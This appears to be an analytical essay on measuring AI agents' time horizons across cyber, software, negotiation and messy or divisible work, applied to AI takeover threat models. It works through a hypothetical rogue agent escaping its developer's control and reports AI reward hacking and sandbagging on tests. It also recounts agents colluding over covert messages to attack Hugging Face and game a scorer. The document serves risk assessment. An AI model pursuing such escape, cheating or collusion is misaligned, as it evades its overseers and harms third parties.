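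AISI also tests agents on "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks that an agent must attack from beginning to end. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and requires 32 steps. The agent starts with a foothold inside the network, which nobody defends. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit on its shorter tasks, and thinks recent models would probably do even better with more tokens.

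A newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts.

An agent must be very reliable at each step to complete a 32-step attack. If every step is equally hard and one failure ends the attempt, a 60% success rate overall requires a 98.4% success rate at each step, and a 30% rate overall requires 96.3%. Cutting the failure rate per step by a little more than half, from 3.7% to 1.6%, therefore doubles the chance of completing the attack. In reality, an agent can often recover from a failed step, so its success rate per attempt at a step may be lower than these figures.

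AISI doesn't calculate a horizon from the ranges because it has only two. If The Last Ones would take a human expert 20 hours, Mythos Preview would have a horizon of over 20 hours on this kind of attack, and GPT-5.5 would have a shorter one. Both models can sometimes complete a long attack, but ten attempts each are too few to rank them with confidence. The 95% interval for the success rate is 26% to 88% for Mythos Preview and 7% to 65% for GPT-5.5.

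These results also provide little evidence about how models would perform on a network that is being monitored. A defender who notices one step of an attack can block the next. AISI is adding active defences to its tests, which should show how well models perform when defenders respond.

### Skills that are hard to put on the scale

Evidence about AI capabilities in biology usually isn't expressed as task lengths. For example, the UK government says that AI systems outperform PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and help non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously couldn't do. To measure the length of a laboratory task, researchers would have to decide whether to count waiting time. Growing a cell culture might take three weeks but only 20 hours of work at the bench.

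Persuasion is also hard to measure as a time horizon. Measuring a time horizon requires tasks that an agent either completes or fails, such as getting a particular official to sign a permit, and a record of how long skilled people take to complete them. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues measured shifts in opinion, which are a matter of degree. They found that AI moved people's opinions further than expert humans did in conversations of about 14 minutes.

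We can't infer a time horizon for negotiation from METR's original tasks, because none of them involves another autonomous agent, according to a METR statement that Witkin quotes. The length of a negotiation also depends on the other side. A seller who takes a week to answer each message makes the negotiation longer but not much harder.

METR now tests research judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR had models score philosophical arguments in November 2026, the models did worse than people. This is evidence that AI's skills are uneven, but a lower score on one task isn't enough to estimate a time horizon for judgement in general.

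### Which domain governs a scenario

A hypothetical agent has a 50% time horizon of 40 hours in cyberattacks, 10 hours in software and 30 minutes in negotiation. It is trying to set up copies of itself outside its developer's control. To do this, it has to break into a company and steal money, which would take a human expert 20 hours, and write software to manage its copies, which would take eight. It also has to persuade the owner of a small server company to rent machines to a customer without identity papers, which would take a skilled negotiator two hours.

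The domain this plan uses most is a poor guide to its feasibility, because the agent needs the two hours of negotiation as much as the 20 hours of hacking. If the owner refuses, the agent has money and software but nowhere to run. Two thirds of the 30 hours are cyberattack work, and the agent's horizon there is twice as long as the break-in requires, so that domain alone makes the plan look feasible. Judging by the main domain works well for an attack like The Last Ones, which is cyber work throughout. METR chose the fields it tests partly by similar reasoning.

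A second approach treats the plan as a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. On METR's curve with b at 0.6, the agent's chances are:

| Job | Length | Agent's horizon | Horizon divided by length | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 20 hours | 40 hours | 2 | 65% |
| Management software | 8 hours | 10 hours | 1.25 | 55% |
| Negotiation | 2 hours | 30 minutes | 0.25 | 23% |

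If success at one job doesn't affect the others, the whole plan works about 8% of the time. Improvement in the weakest domain, negotiation, helps most. Doubling the agent's negotiation horizon would raise the plan's success rate to about 13%, while doubling its cyber horizon would raise it to about 10%.

The weakest link need not be the domain with the shortest horizon. If a five-minute email were enough to convince the owner, the agent would succeed at that step 82% of the time, and software would become the weakest link. If the agent had to rob a company whose defences would hold up an expert for 400 hours, its chance of breaking in would be only 12%, although cyber is its best domain. What we should compare is

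h_i / t_i,

where h_i is the agent's horizon in domain i and t_i is the length of the longest task the plan requires there. As long as success falls off equally steeply in every domain, the domain with the smallest ratio governs.

Even then, the chain describes only one route. The agent could approach five server companies, and with a 23% chance at each, it would convince at least one owner 73% of the time if the attempts were independent. It could also look for a company that doesn't ask for papers. A scenario is as feasible as its easiest route, so a step that the agent would probably fail is reassuring only if every route contains such a step.

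The third approach is to consider only software, on the theory that an agent with enough software skill can obtain whatever else it needs. For example, an agent that negotiates poorly could earn money to hire a human negotiator, break into the server company instead of persuading its owner, or help train a model that negotiates better.

The invented agent could use its software skill to earn money and hire a negotiator, which would make up for a good part of the ability it lacks, but not all of it. Suppose that a freelance programming job takes a person ten hours and pays $500, and that a negotiator charges $1,000. The agent completes half of such jobs, so it needs about four attempts to earn the fee. Those attempts would take a person 40 hours, or an agent five times as fast eight hours. The agent must still choose the negotiator, explain an odd request and keep the person from calling the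 police. If the longest of these conversations takes 20 minutes, the agent would get through it about 59% of the time, compared with 23% for the original negotiation.

Training an AI to negotiate better takes computing power and a way to tell good negotiation from bad. An agent can learn within a day whether a customer bought something, but it might need months to learn whether an official trusts it. Software skill is therefore least likely to make up for weakness in the kinds of persuasion that a long campaign for power would need.

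The best guide to what a present system can do is its weakest skill among those the easiest route requires. The software horizon is more useful for estimating how long a weakness will last. The hypothetical agent's negotiation horizon must double twice to reach two hours, which would take eight months at the recent pace in software. It could take less time if AI speeds up the research, or much longer if nobody finds a good way to score negotiations.

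### Averages and profiles

Averaging the three horizons would hide most of this variation. The ordinary mean of 40 hours, 10 hours and 30 minutes is about 17 hours. The geometric mean, which suits a logarithmic scale better, is just under six hours. The result also depends on how we divide the domains. If we count website attacks and reverse engineering separately, at 40 hours each, the ordinary mean rises to 23 hours even though the agent hasn't changed.

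Compare a second agent with a horizon of six hours in all three domains. It has almost the same geometric mean as the first, and its chance of completing the plan above is also about 8%. But the two agents call for different precautions:

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| 20-hour break-in | 65% | 26% |
| 8-hour software job | 55% | 44% |
| 2-hour negotiation | 23% | 72% |

A company should worry about its network if it faces the first agent, and more about what its staff might agree to if it faces the second.

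People already use general indices to estimate horizons. Naam describes a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used an internal Anthropic index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate may be reasonable for tasks like METR's, but it can't be applied to negotiation or laboratory work, because the conversion was worked out on METR's tasks.

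Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, and this objection applies to averages too. Any success rate above zero at making scientific breakthroughs would be transformative, and raising the rate further would matter much less. An average that counts equal rises in score as equal progress would hide this difference.

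A profile lists each domain separately, with the success rate and the source of the figure. A partial one for the systems discussed here would look like this:

| Kind of work | Horizon | System | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's software, machine-learning and cyber tasks | At least 16 hours at 50%, about 4 hours at 80% | Claude Mythos Preview | Few longer tasks |
| AISI's self-contained cyber tasks | 16 minutes at 80% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Token limit |
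| The same cyber tasks | Too long for AISI to measure well | Claude Mythos Preview | Longest task is 12 hours |
| Desktop computer use | About a minute at 50% | Best models of mid-2025 | Out of date |
| OpenAI's own research work | About 16 minutes at 80% | OpenAI's agents in 2026 | Includes Naam's adjustment |
| Negotiation | Not measured by METR's original tasks | | No other agents in the tasks |

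The rows aren't directly comparable, since they use different success rates, models and human workers. To assess a threat model, we would want to test one system in every domain at the same success rate, and to know the longest task the scenario requires in each. If a domain hasn't been measured, we should leave its entry blank. If we filled the negotiation row with the software horizon, we would be assuming that an agent able to write a program that takes a person 16 hours could also win over a hostile official if that took a person just as long. Entering zero would mean treating the lack of a test as evidence that the agent can't negotiate.

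## Messiness, ambiguity and sparse feedback

Two tasks in the same field can take a person the same amount of time but differ in how clear the goal is and how soon mistakes come to light. A programmer might spend an hour repairing a function that fails an automatic test, and another hour redesigning a menu that customers dislike. Rerunning the test shows at once whether the repair works, but the programmer may wait weeks to learn whether customers like the new menu. METR calls such complications "messiness". A takeover would involve far more of it than METR's test tasks, which have little.

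### What the test tasks leave out

METR's original paper lists five systematic differences between its tasks and real ones, which Witkin cites in his critique:

| | METR's original tasks | Real work |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | A program scores every solution | People may disagree about whether the result is good |
| Other agents | None take part | Colleagues, customers and rivals react |
| Resources | Few tasks require using something scarce efficiently | Money and time run out |
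| Mistakes | Few tasks punish them | One error can lose a client or destroy data |
| Environment | Stays the same unless the agent changes it | Changes while the work goes on |

Automatic scoring probably has the widest effects. METR has to ask for solutions in a form a program can check, which leaves less room for open-ended work and for judging what is worth doing. Lee points out that in a real workplace, it may be unclear which task needs doing, and the goal may change along the way.

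Improving a test can also remove some of the messiness of real work. When METR (2026) assembled TH1.1, it revised or removed tasks with confusing descriptions. This makes the measurement fairer, because an agent shouldn't fail for misreading a badly written instruction. But employees often get such instructions, and part of their skill is knowing whom to ask for clarification.

### METR's 16 messiness factors

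METR scored the longer tasks in TH1 on 16 messiness factors, such as whether a task is novel, limits resources or takes place in a changing environment. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. When METR split the tasks into a tidier and a messier group, performance improved at a similar pace in both, and METR found no sign of a plateau in the messier group.

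METR's researchers also read records of failed runs and noticed that agents struggled when they had no clear feedback and when they had to look for information they had not been given.

Agents succeeded less often on messier tasks, even after METR allowed for task length. Length is measured by the time people take, so if a changing environment slows people down, the measurement already includes that delay. Messiness, or something correlated with it, therefore seems to hinder agents more than it hinders people.

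The similar trend is harder to interpret because a program scored every task and none involved another autonomous agent. Even the messier group was tidy compared with ordinary office work, and METR's comparison can't show what happens without automatic scoring or with an opponent present. Most of the models in the paper also came out before developers trained heavily on problems with checkable answers. If that training favours tidy tasks, the two trends may have diverged since. METR accepts that progress could be meaningfully slower on the work needed to automate a software engineer's job.

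### From passing tests to usable code

A 2025 trial gave METR a practical reason to look into this further. METR randomly decided whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on real issues in their own projects. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, a summary of METR's website, reports a 19% slowdown, so an issue that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it. METR might have expected AI to help, because many of the issues took people around an hour, which was also the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

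METR's *Research Update* (2025) looks for the reason. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two of the projects in the trial. One issue was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji in two. The projects' maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR scored the agent's code algorithmically by running tests that the maintainers had written and the agent had not seen. It also scored the code holistically by reading it and judging whether a maintainer could merge it (add it to the project) without substantial extra work.

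The code passed the tests 38% of the time, with a margin of 19 percentage points either way. METR's curve with b at 0.6 predicts about 44% for a model with a 59-minute horizon, so by algorithmic scoring these real issues were about as hard as METR's own tasks. METR then read 15 of the solutions, including four that had passed every test. None was ready to merge:

| Problem | Share of the 11 solutions that failed tests | Share of the 4 solutions that passed |
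|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Inadequate documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair a solution that had passed, and 42 minutes per solution across all 15.

Repair time alone doesn't explain the slowdown. If an issue takes 78 minutes by hand and an agent's attempt takes 42 minutes to repair, the developer saves 36 minutes. To end up 19% slower, the developer would have to spend about 51 more minutes writing instructions, waiting and reading the agent's code. That is possible, but developers in the trial may have used AI quite differently from METR's unattended agent, and METR calls its repair times very rough.

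The sample was also small. If half of all solutions that pass the tests were good enough to merge, METR would have had a 6% chance of finding none among four. Both projects are also large and have stricter standards for documentation and formatting than most software.

METR (2026) got a better estimate by asking maintainers. According to a summary by daily.dev, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified. The agents dated from mid-2024 to mid or late 2025. The maintainers would have merged only about half of the solutions that passed the tests. METR adjusted this figure for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions by having them review human-written solutions too. If they accepted 70% of the human solutions, for instance, an acceptance rate of 35% for AI solutions would count as 50%.

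Rejections on this scale could shorten a time horizon drastically. On METR's curve with b at 0.6, an agent with a 16-hour horizon passes about 98% of ten-minute tasks. If maintainers rejected half of its passing work at every length, they would accept its work on only 49% of ten-minute tasks. The acceptance rate would stay below 50% on even shorter tasks, so the agent would have no 50% horizon. Rejections are probably rarer on very short tasks, so the real effect should be smaller.

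METR doesn't regard the result as a fundamental limit, because the agents, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after a review. Automatic tests can also reject good work. Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* reports that OpenAI checked some of the problems in SWE-bench Verified and found material faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them.

The productivity trial has become hard to repeat. METR says in its February 2026 progress report that it is changing the design because developers now expect a speed-up and use several agents at once, which distorts the measurement. For example, a developer who expects AI to halve the time for a job may not want to do it by hand, and if such jobs drop out of the trial, the measured benefit will be too small. Someone who runs three agents on three issues also can't easily say how long each issue took. We therefore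 can't use the 19% slowdown, which was measured with the tools of early 2025, to judge the models of late 2026.

In November METR tried another design, described in its *Notas de investigación*, the Spanish edition of its research notes. Participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training program, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had the same task and an AI to help, so nobody had a reason to withhold tasks. But this design compares one model with another, so it doesn't measure the advantage of using AI over working without it.

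### The judgement tasks of November 2026

In software, a test can at least catch code that doesn't run. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues also covers work that no program can score, chosen for its relevance to automating AI research. For example, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. A good evaluation measures something worth knowing and is hard to cheat on, and recognising one takes experience.

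Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, yet newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, models had been "clearly below the bar". These results are compatible if a design can clear the bar without being worth running. On that reading, models improved noticeably within a year but had not yet designed an evaluation that METR would want to use.

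Models also rated philosophical arguments, and were worse at it than people. But someone has to decide which ratings are right, so a result like this depends more on human opinion than the result of a software test does.

The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. Grades like "borderline above the bar" can show whether models are improving, but we can't calculate a doubling time from two of them.

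### Why checkable work may improve faster

The usual explanation for the gap is reinforcement learning, which depends on scoring a model's attempts. A computer that can test a piece of code in one minute can score 1,440 attempts a day, but if it takes six months to learn whether a research direction was worth choosing, the developer gets only two scores a year.

The model also improves mainly at whatever is scored. When the tests check only whether code works, good documentation does not raise the score. This fits METR's finding that inadequate documentation was nearly as common in solutions that passed as in those that failed.

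An agent may even learn reward hacking this way. According to Notes from the Circus, AISI said in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating tried to cheat. Some searched the internet for solutions or probed the testing software for leaks. Skill at cheating would raise an agent's score without making it more useful to an employer.

Benchmark results fit the explanation, but they are weaker evidence for it than they look. In October 2025 Bengio and colleagues described striking gains where answers are easy to verify, such as a rise from about 10% to 25% within a year on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. Researchers can also measure progress most easily on such problems, so they would see large gains there even if models were improving just as fast at everything else.

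### A lag or a barrier

Even if training favours checkable work, other skills might not fall further behind. METR's 2025 agent made decent but incomplete progress on documentation and testing, which led METR to suggest that such skills could be improving about as fast as core programming, but from a lower level.

Suppose that an agent's horizon is 16 hours on tidy tasks and two hours on messy ones, and that the tidy horizon doubles every four months. If the messy horizon grows equally fast, it always trails by 12 months. If it doubles every eight months, the delay grows to 24 months within two years:

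| | Tidy horizon | Messy horizon, same growth | Messy horizon, half the growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 16 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| After one year | 128 hours | 16 hours | 5.7 hours |
| After two years | 1,024 hours | 128 hours | 16 hours |

METR's comparison of tidier and messier tasks and the year's improvement in designing evaluations both support a constant lag. But according to daily.dev's summary of METR's merging study, the quality that maintainers saw may have improved more slowly than test scores, though this finding was less certain than the others. Naam also thinks the gap is widening, based on OpenAI's internal data.

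A language model might be able to replace the automatic scorer. For example, a developer could have one model grade another's documentation and get thousands of scores a day for work that previously needed a human reader. METR thinks the gap is less likely to be a fundamental barrier if such judges work well on messier tasks. But if the judge can't recognise good work, the other model will learn to produce whatever the judge scores highly. The ratings of philosophical arguments are discouraging, since a model that is worse than people at rating arguments would be poorly suited to training another model to argue.

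A lag seems more likely for documentation and code style, because a project can write down its standards and a model can check work against them. It is harder to write a checklist for choosing a research question or anticipating an opponent. Fast progress on documentation and code style would be weak evidence about progress on these harder-to-specify tasks.

### Opponents, unstated goals and late feedback

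The TH1 tasks closest to conflict are five that involve writing code robust to an adversary. None of them has an opponent who studies the agent's methods and changes tactics. Such an opponent can make a task much harder. Suppose an agent with a 16-hour horizon has to break into a company four times, and each break-in would take an expert four hours. On METR's curve with b at 0.6, and with independent attempts, the agent succeeds at all four about 35% of the time. If the security team learns enough from each break-in to make the next one take twice as long, the four take 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours, and the agent's chance falls to about 9%. This calculation accounts only for the extra length, so the chance is lower still if agents also cope worse than people with an opponent who adapts.

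METR's instructions also state what an agent has to achieve, but even an AI that wanted to take over would have to work out for itself whether to win over officials, steal money or wait, and when it had enough power to act openly.

An agent attempting a takeover might get feedback only once. A coding agent can run the tests after every change, but an agent that lies to an official may get a polite reply and learn weeks later, when its servers are shut down, that the official reported it. It also couldn't practise on real takeovers, as a model can practise on thousands of programming problems. It could rehearse in a simulation, but this would help only to the extent that the simulated officials behaved like real ones.

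Some of the shortcomings that METR found would matter less to a rogue agent than to an employer. A program that copies a model to a rented server can be badly documented as long as it runs. But METR considers it somewhat unlikely that AI agents could ignore standards like documentation in general, because these standards become useful as projects grow, and an agent running an operation for months would have to maintain its own code. A rogue agent would also lack a helpful reviewer, so its situation is more like METR's merging study, in which agents had no chance to revise, than like office work.

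Many steps towards a takeover might be fairly tidy. An agent that breaks into a computer usually knows at once that it has succeeded, and developers can train models on such tasks. Persuasion can also give quick feedback, as in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, where participants rated their agreement with a proposal right after discussing it. But an agent that spends a year winning an official's trust would get no such rating.

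Researchers who staged a takeover to test a model might underestimate what it could do, because the model might recognise the staging and hold back. In work that appears in METR's November notes, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor studied 19 tests of alignment and 36 of capability and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart.

### A second axis

We could add messiness to the scale by drawing a second axis at right angles to task length. A simple version gives a task one point for each complication on METR's list: no automatic check, other agents, scarce resources, costly mistakes and a changing environment. Here are four tasks on both axes. The points are rough judgements, as are the times for the last two tasks:

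| Task | Time for a person | Messiness | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a script that converts a data file | 56 minutes | 0 | A program can check the output |
| Recreating a complex program without seeing its code | Weeks | 0 | A program can compare the copy with the original |
| Persuading a server owner to rent to a customer without papers | 2 hours | 3 | The owner reacts, may change the terms and may call the police |
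| Keeping rogue copies hidden from investigators | Months | 5 | All five complications apply |

Agents can already complete some versions of the task of recreating the program, while METR found them weak at modelling adversaries. Yet recreating the program looks much harder than persuading the owner if the tasks are compared by length alone.

To use both axes, suppose that each point of messiness divides an agent's horizon by the same factor c. If h₀ is its horizon on tidy tasks and m is the messiness score, then

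h(m) = h₀ / c^m.

Nobody has measured c. These are the results for an agent with a 16-hour horizon on tidy tasks, again with b at 0.6:

| c | Horizon at 3 points | Chance of persuading the owner | Horizon at 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.7 hours | 68% | 2.1 hours |
| 2 | 2 hours | 50% | 30 minutes |
| 3 | 36 minutes | 26% | 4 minutes |

Whether the agent can persuade the owner depends heavily on c. Even the smallest value of c leaves the agent's horizon far short of the months it would need to stay hidden, if hiding is one long task rather than a series of short ones. If performance on messy tasks trails performance on tidy ones by a constant lag, c stays the same as models improve, and each point of messiness adds a fixed delay. That delay is four months if c is 2 and horizons double every four months. If messiness is more of a barrier than a lag, c grows as horizons on tidy tasks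 lengthen.

The formula gives every complication the same weight, although an intelligent opponent is presumably a bigger obstacle than a tight budget. Researchers could measure the effect of each complication separately by giving agents the same task with and without it, such as a break-in with and without a security team. They would also have to time people on both versions, because a security team slows human attackers too, and only the agents' additional loss counts towards c. AISI's tests with active defences could provide the agents' results.

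## Long serial tasks and work that can be divided

A time horizon describes one agent working on one task, but a company or a rogue AI can run thousands of copies of an agent. If the copies can divide a long job among themselves, agents with short horizons could do work that takes a person months or years, and the horizon would understate the threat.

### Ngo's claim about very long projects

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo ends his ladder at one year because he thinks longer projects can almost always be split into parts that don't require the full context, though seeing the whole often helps people. His example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove.

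The history of the proof partly supports him. In 1986 Ken Ribet proved that the theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, and Andrew Wiles could build on that result without taking part in the work. But Wiles then spent about seven years on the conjecture, mostly alone, and it is much less clear how he could have divided that work among several people. A reviewer found a gap in his proof, and he needed another year and Richard Taylor's help to repair it.

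Ngo made the claim only about projects longer than a year. If it also holds for shorter ones, a project that takes one person a working year might split into 125 parts of 16 hours, each within the horizon of the best agents of 2026.

Some work has to happen in a fixed order, as when builders lay the foundations before putting up the walls. The order limits how fast a team can finish, but a different worker can do each step. Other work, such as debugging a complex system, needs one worker who remembers everything so far. If such work takes longer than an agent's horizon, running more copies of the agent won't get it done.

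### How much time copies save

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the time a team needs. If a project takes one worker W hours, and S of those hours have to happen in order, then N equally good workers need

T = S + (W − S)/N.

Suppose a project takes one AI 10,000 hours, and 1,000 of those hours are work that must be done in sequence. A thousand copies of the AI could divide the other 9,000 hours and finish them in nine, so the project would take 1,009 hours. Even a million copies would need at least 1,000 hours, so adding copies can't make the project more than ten times as fast.

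The formula assumes that copies need no coordination. Suppose instead that each copy adds half an hour to the serial part, because a coordinator has to brief it and read its results:

| Copies | Time without coordination | Time with half an hour per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,900 hours | 1,905 hours |
| 100 | 1,090 hours | 1,140 hours |
| 1,000 | 1,009 hours | 1,509 hours |

The fastest team now has about 134 copies, and a team of 1,000 takes a third longer than that one.

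These are hours of human work. Agents that work five times as fast as people and never stop would finish 1,009 of them in less than nine days. Serial work therefore gives people much time only if it includes waiting for something that AI can't speed up.

### Errors across 100 parts

Suppose a project has 100 parts and an agent succeeds at each part 80% of the time. The chance that it succeeds at all 100 on the first attempt is 0.8^100, or about one in five billion.

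Now add a perfect checker and allow up to five attempts at each part. All five attempts fail with probability 0.2^5, or 0.032%, so the whole project succeeds with probability

(1 − 0.2^5)^100 ≈ 97%.

This takes about 125 attempts on average, a quarter more than doing each part once. Making the agent more reliable helps far less, since an agent with a 99% chance of succeeding at each part, but no checker, completes the whole project 37% of the time.

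The result depends heavily on how good the checker is. Here is the same project with a checker that accepts all good work but also lets some bad work through:

| Bad work the checker accepts | Chance that the whole project succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| 1% | 76% |
| 5% | 28% |
| 10% | 8% |
| 50% | Less than 1 in 100,000 |

For a project like this, the scarce skills are planning parts that fit together and checking them. A long task horizon matters less. Testing each part separately can't reveal a bad plan, because 100 correct parts may still not work together.

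The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, but an agent that fails a task usually fails it again. If each part has a 1% chance of being impossible for the agent, the project succeeds at most 37% of the time, however many attempts the agent gets. To do better, the planner would have to notice any impossible part and find a way round it.

Checking may also get harder as agents improve. METR warns that an agent needing half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more work. Five attempts are possible only where a failed attempt doesn't alert anyone.

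### Cotra's argument about very long tasks

In early 2026 Ajeya Cotra, by then at METR, argued in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* that human work becomes easier to divide as it gets longer. An hour of debugging is hard to split among several people because each action depends on everything before it. A simple browser game that takes a day to build has parts, but they keep affecting each other. The rules, for example, depend on the graphics. In a month-long project to create an online shop, one person can build the checkout while another builds the inventory panel. Projects that take years of work nearly always have milestones and teams.

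Cotra therefore suspects that most large software projects are really a series of tasks that take a few weeks each, just as a school test with 100 questions is really 100 tasks of 30 seconds each. If an extreme version of this is true, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Some agents would divide up the work and others would do the parts. With good records, none of them would need to understand the whole project.

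"Consistently" implies a success rate higher than 50%. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about four hours in May 2026, which is 4.3 doublings short of 80 hours. At four months per doubling, agents would reach an 80% horizon of 80 hours around October 2027.

Cotra doubts that the extreme version will fully work, because people on a project benefit from an intuitive sense of the bigger picture that no list of tasks captures. She guesses that dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that sense might itself be a two-month task. Division would then only reduce the horizon an agent needs from six months to two, a difference of 1.6 doublings, which brings the date forward by about six months. But she also notes that agents are cheaper and more patient than people, so they could keep far more thorough records than any human team.

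Byrnes's example of a month he spent developing a new kind of lidar is the best objection to applying Cotra's argument outside software. Ten people with three days each would presumably not have formed the concepts he built up. Cotra also allows for such cases, suggesting that a mathematician who struggles with a conjecture for a year may be doing a real year-long task. Byrnes thought that following a very long plot was easier for AI partly because the work can run in parallel.

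Another objection is that, as METR points out, all its tasks are self-contained, whereas most months-long human work requires collaboration. An agent may pass an 80-hour test without having to take over a colleague's half-finished work or explain its own, but a project divided among several workers consists largely of such handovers.

If Cotra is right, the usual way of timing people exaggerates the difficulty of long projects. A colleague of hers has proposed measuring tasks by the calendar time a large team needs instead of the time one person needs. The two have been nearly the same on METR's tasks so far, because those tasks are short. For the 10,000-hour project above, solo time is ten times team time. If an agent improved steadily on the team scale, its progress on the solo scale would seem to speed up sharply once it reached tasks that divide well, even though it was still gaining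 skill at the same rate.

### Evidence from teams of agents

Agents have completed some very long software projects. Planned Obsolescence mentions a web browser, a C compiler (which turns C programs into instructions a computer can run) and a port of a large game, each of which would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than most people had expected and better than the agents' measured horizons suggested. Cotra does not say what the projects cost. All had very precise specifications, so agents could check their own progress, for example by testing whether the compiler translated a program correctly. The projects are good evidence that agents can do long work when it is easy to check.

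Checking often fails when the answer is less obvious. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, mostly on questions that require searching the web or reading files. The error typically occurred about 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something the agents had seen or written contradicted the error before the run ended, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but none of the responses removed the error.

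The sample contains only failures, so these percentages don't measure how often teams of agents fail, and an AI model did the annotation. They do show that adding agents does not by itself add a check on the work. Restarting from an earlier point would have been enough to fix only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the restarted agents would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again.

### The Hugging Face incident

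The largest known case of agents dividing work among themselves occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to leave each other messages on an internal system. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

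Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve in the intended way, and they aimed to trick the automatic scorer into passing them. The agent that started the main message board posted a request for help on the evening of 8 July. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

The next morning it handed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a larger budget. The newcomer decided to delegate and sent out hundreds of assignments over the following days, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Other agents passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to the newcomer. On 11 July one agent found a weakness in Hugging Face's systems and another confirmed it. Within hours, hundreds of agents dropped other projects, and many specialised in one part of the attack.

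The agents invented rules for sharing work, such as naming an owner for each shared file and letting others veto risky changes. In one case, an owner stopped responding, so a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and then took over. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. In another case, an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when none came. Agents sometimes overwrote each other's work.

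Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Part of the reason is that some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own task, and the results could arrive after an agent's run had ended, when only the others could use them. But they could not run the main model themselves, so they had no lone agent to compare with the group, and they find it hard to say how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

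The group had not reached its main goal by 13 July, when the study period ended. By then Hugging Face had shut the agents out, and many runs, including those of all 11 leading coordinators of the attack, had stopped at around the same time for unknown reasons. OpenAI says the group completed its objectives. The two accounts may refer to different goals, because the agents got into Hugging Face's systems but did not find the general method of cheating they were looking for.

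The agents didn't need one. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. They held back because they had read a paper about the test and believed from it that the scorer would also check how they obtained the answer. OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, so they could have passed just by submitting the answers. Hundreds of agents divided the work for days because of this one false belief, which was hard to test because submitting an answer ended an agent's run.

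Ngo predicted that by the end of 2025 AIs in a shared environment would cooperate on a complex task without being trained to work together. This incident happened half a year after that deadline and doesn't clearly meet his condition, because an OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had practised collaborating in some of their training.

The investigation was also divided work. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of computing credits to have agents read some 1,300 records, roughly $300 per record. Many records ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers could not have covered them in that time without AI. But the agents wrote over a thousand pages of analysis that was hard to check. One agent left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. Wijk and colleagues expect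 they missed other errors.

### Which parts of a takeover divide

The steps of a takeover differ greatly in how well copies could share them. These are rough judgements:

| Work | How well it divides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searching many computer systems for flaws | Very well | Each copy takes a different system, and success is easy to recognise |
| Persuading many people | Very well | Each conversation is short and separate |
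| Keeping servers running in many places | Fairly well | Copies can work from shared records |
| Winning one official's trust | Poorly | Each message has to fit everything the official has heard before |
| Keeping one secret plan consistent | Poorly | All copies must tell compatible lies, and any of them can expose the plan |
| Waiting for a factory or a power station | Not at all | Construction takes as long as it takes |

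An agent's horizon is a poor guide to the danger in the first two rows, where the number of copies and the cost of running them matter more. An AI that finds one flaw in every 1,000 systems it examines will find about ten if its copies examine 10,000, even if each examination is only an hour's work.

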